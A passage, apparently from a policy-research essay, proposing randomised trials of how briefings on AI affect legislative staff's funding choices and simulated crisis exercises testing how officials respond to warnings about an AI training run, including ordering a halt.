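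Randomised trials can test a single link in the chain, as the experiments with Pakistani officers and Brazilian mayors did. A trial could also test whether briefings encourage racing. Researchers might randomly assign legislative staff to hear about AI's power, its dangers, or something unrelated. Some weeks later, they could ask each person to choose between funding faster development and funding safety tests. With about 170 people in each group, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share who chose safety tests.

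If the briefing on AI's power made people choose speed, its supporters would have a strong reason to change it before showing it to anyone senior. The opposite result would be encouraging, though staff who prefer safety tests on a questionnaire may act differently when a company threatens to move abroad. The trial also would not show whether more safety tests lower the risk of catastrophe.

Simulated crises let researchers repeatedly observe decisions that may never occur in real life. Researchers could give 40 teams of officials the same unclear warning about a training run. Half the teams, chosen at random, would first rehearse or receive a written procedure for ordering a halt. The researchers could measure how long each team took to check the warning, whether it considered a joint halt with the rival, and how often it raised a false alarm. American and Chinese officials could work through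 the same scenario separately and be scored the same way.

These exercises test the quality of decisions better than they test values. Players face no real voters or companies, so a team that halts a training run in an exercise might still let it continue in reality. Failure is easier to interpret, because officials who have a day to prepare and still cannot find out which agency has the authority to stop a run will probably not find out any faster during an emergency.
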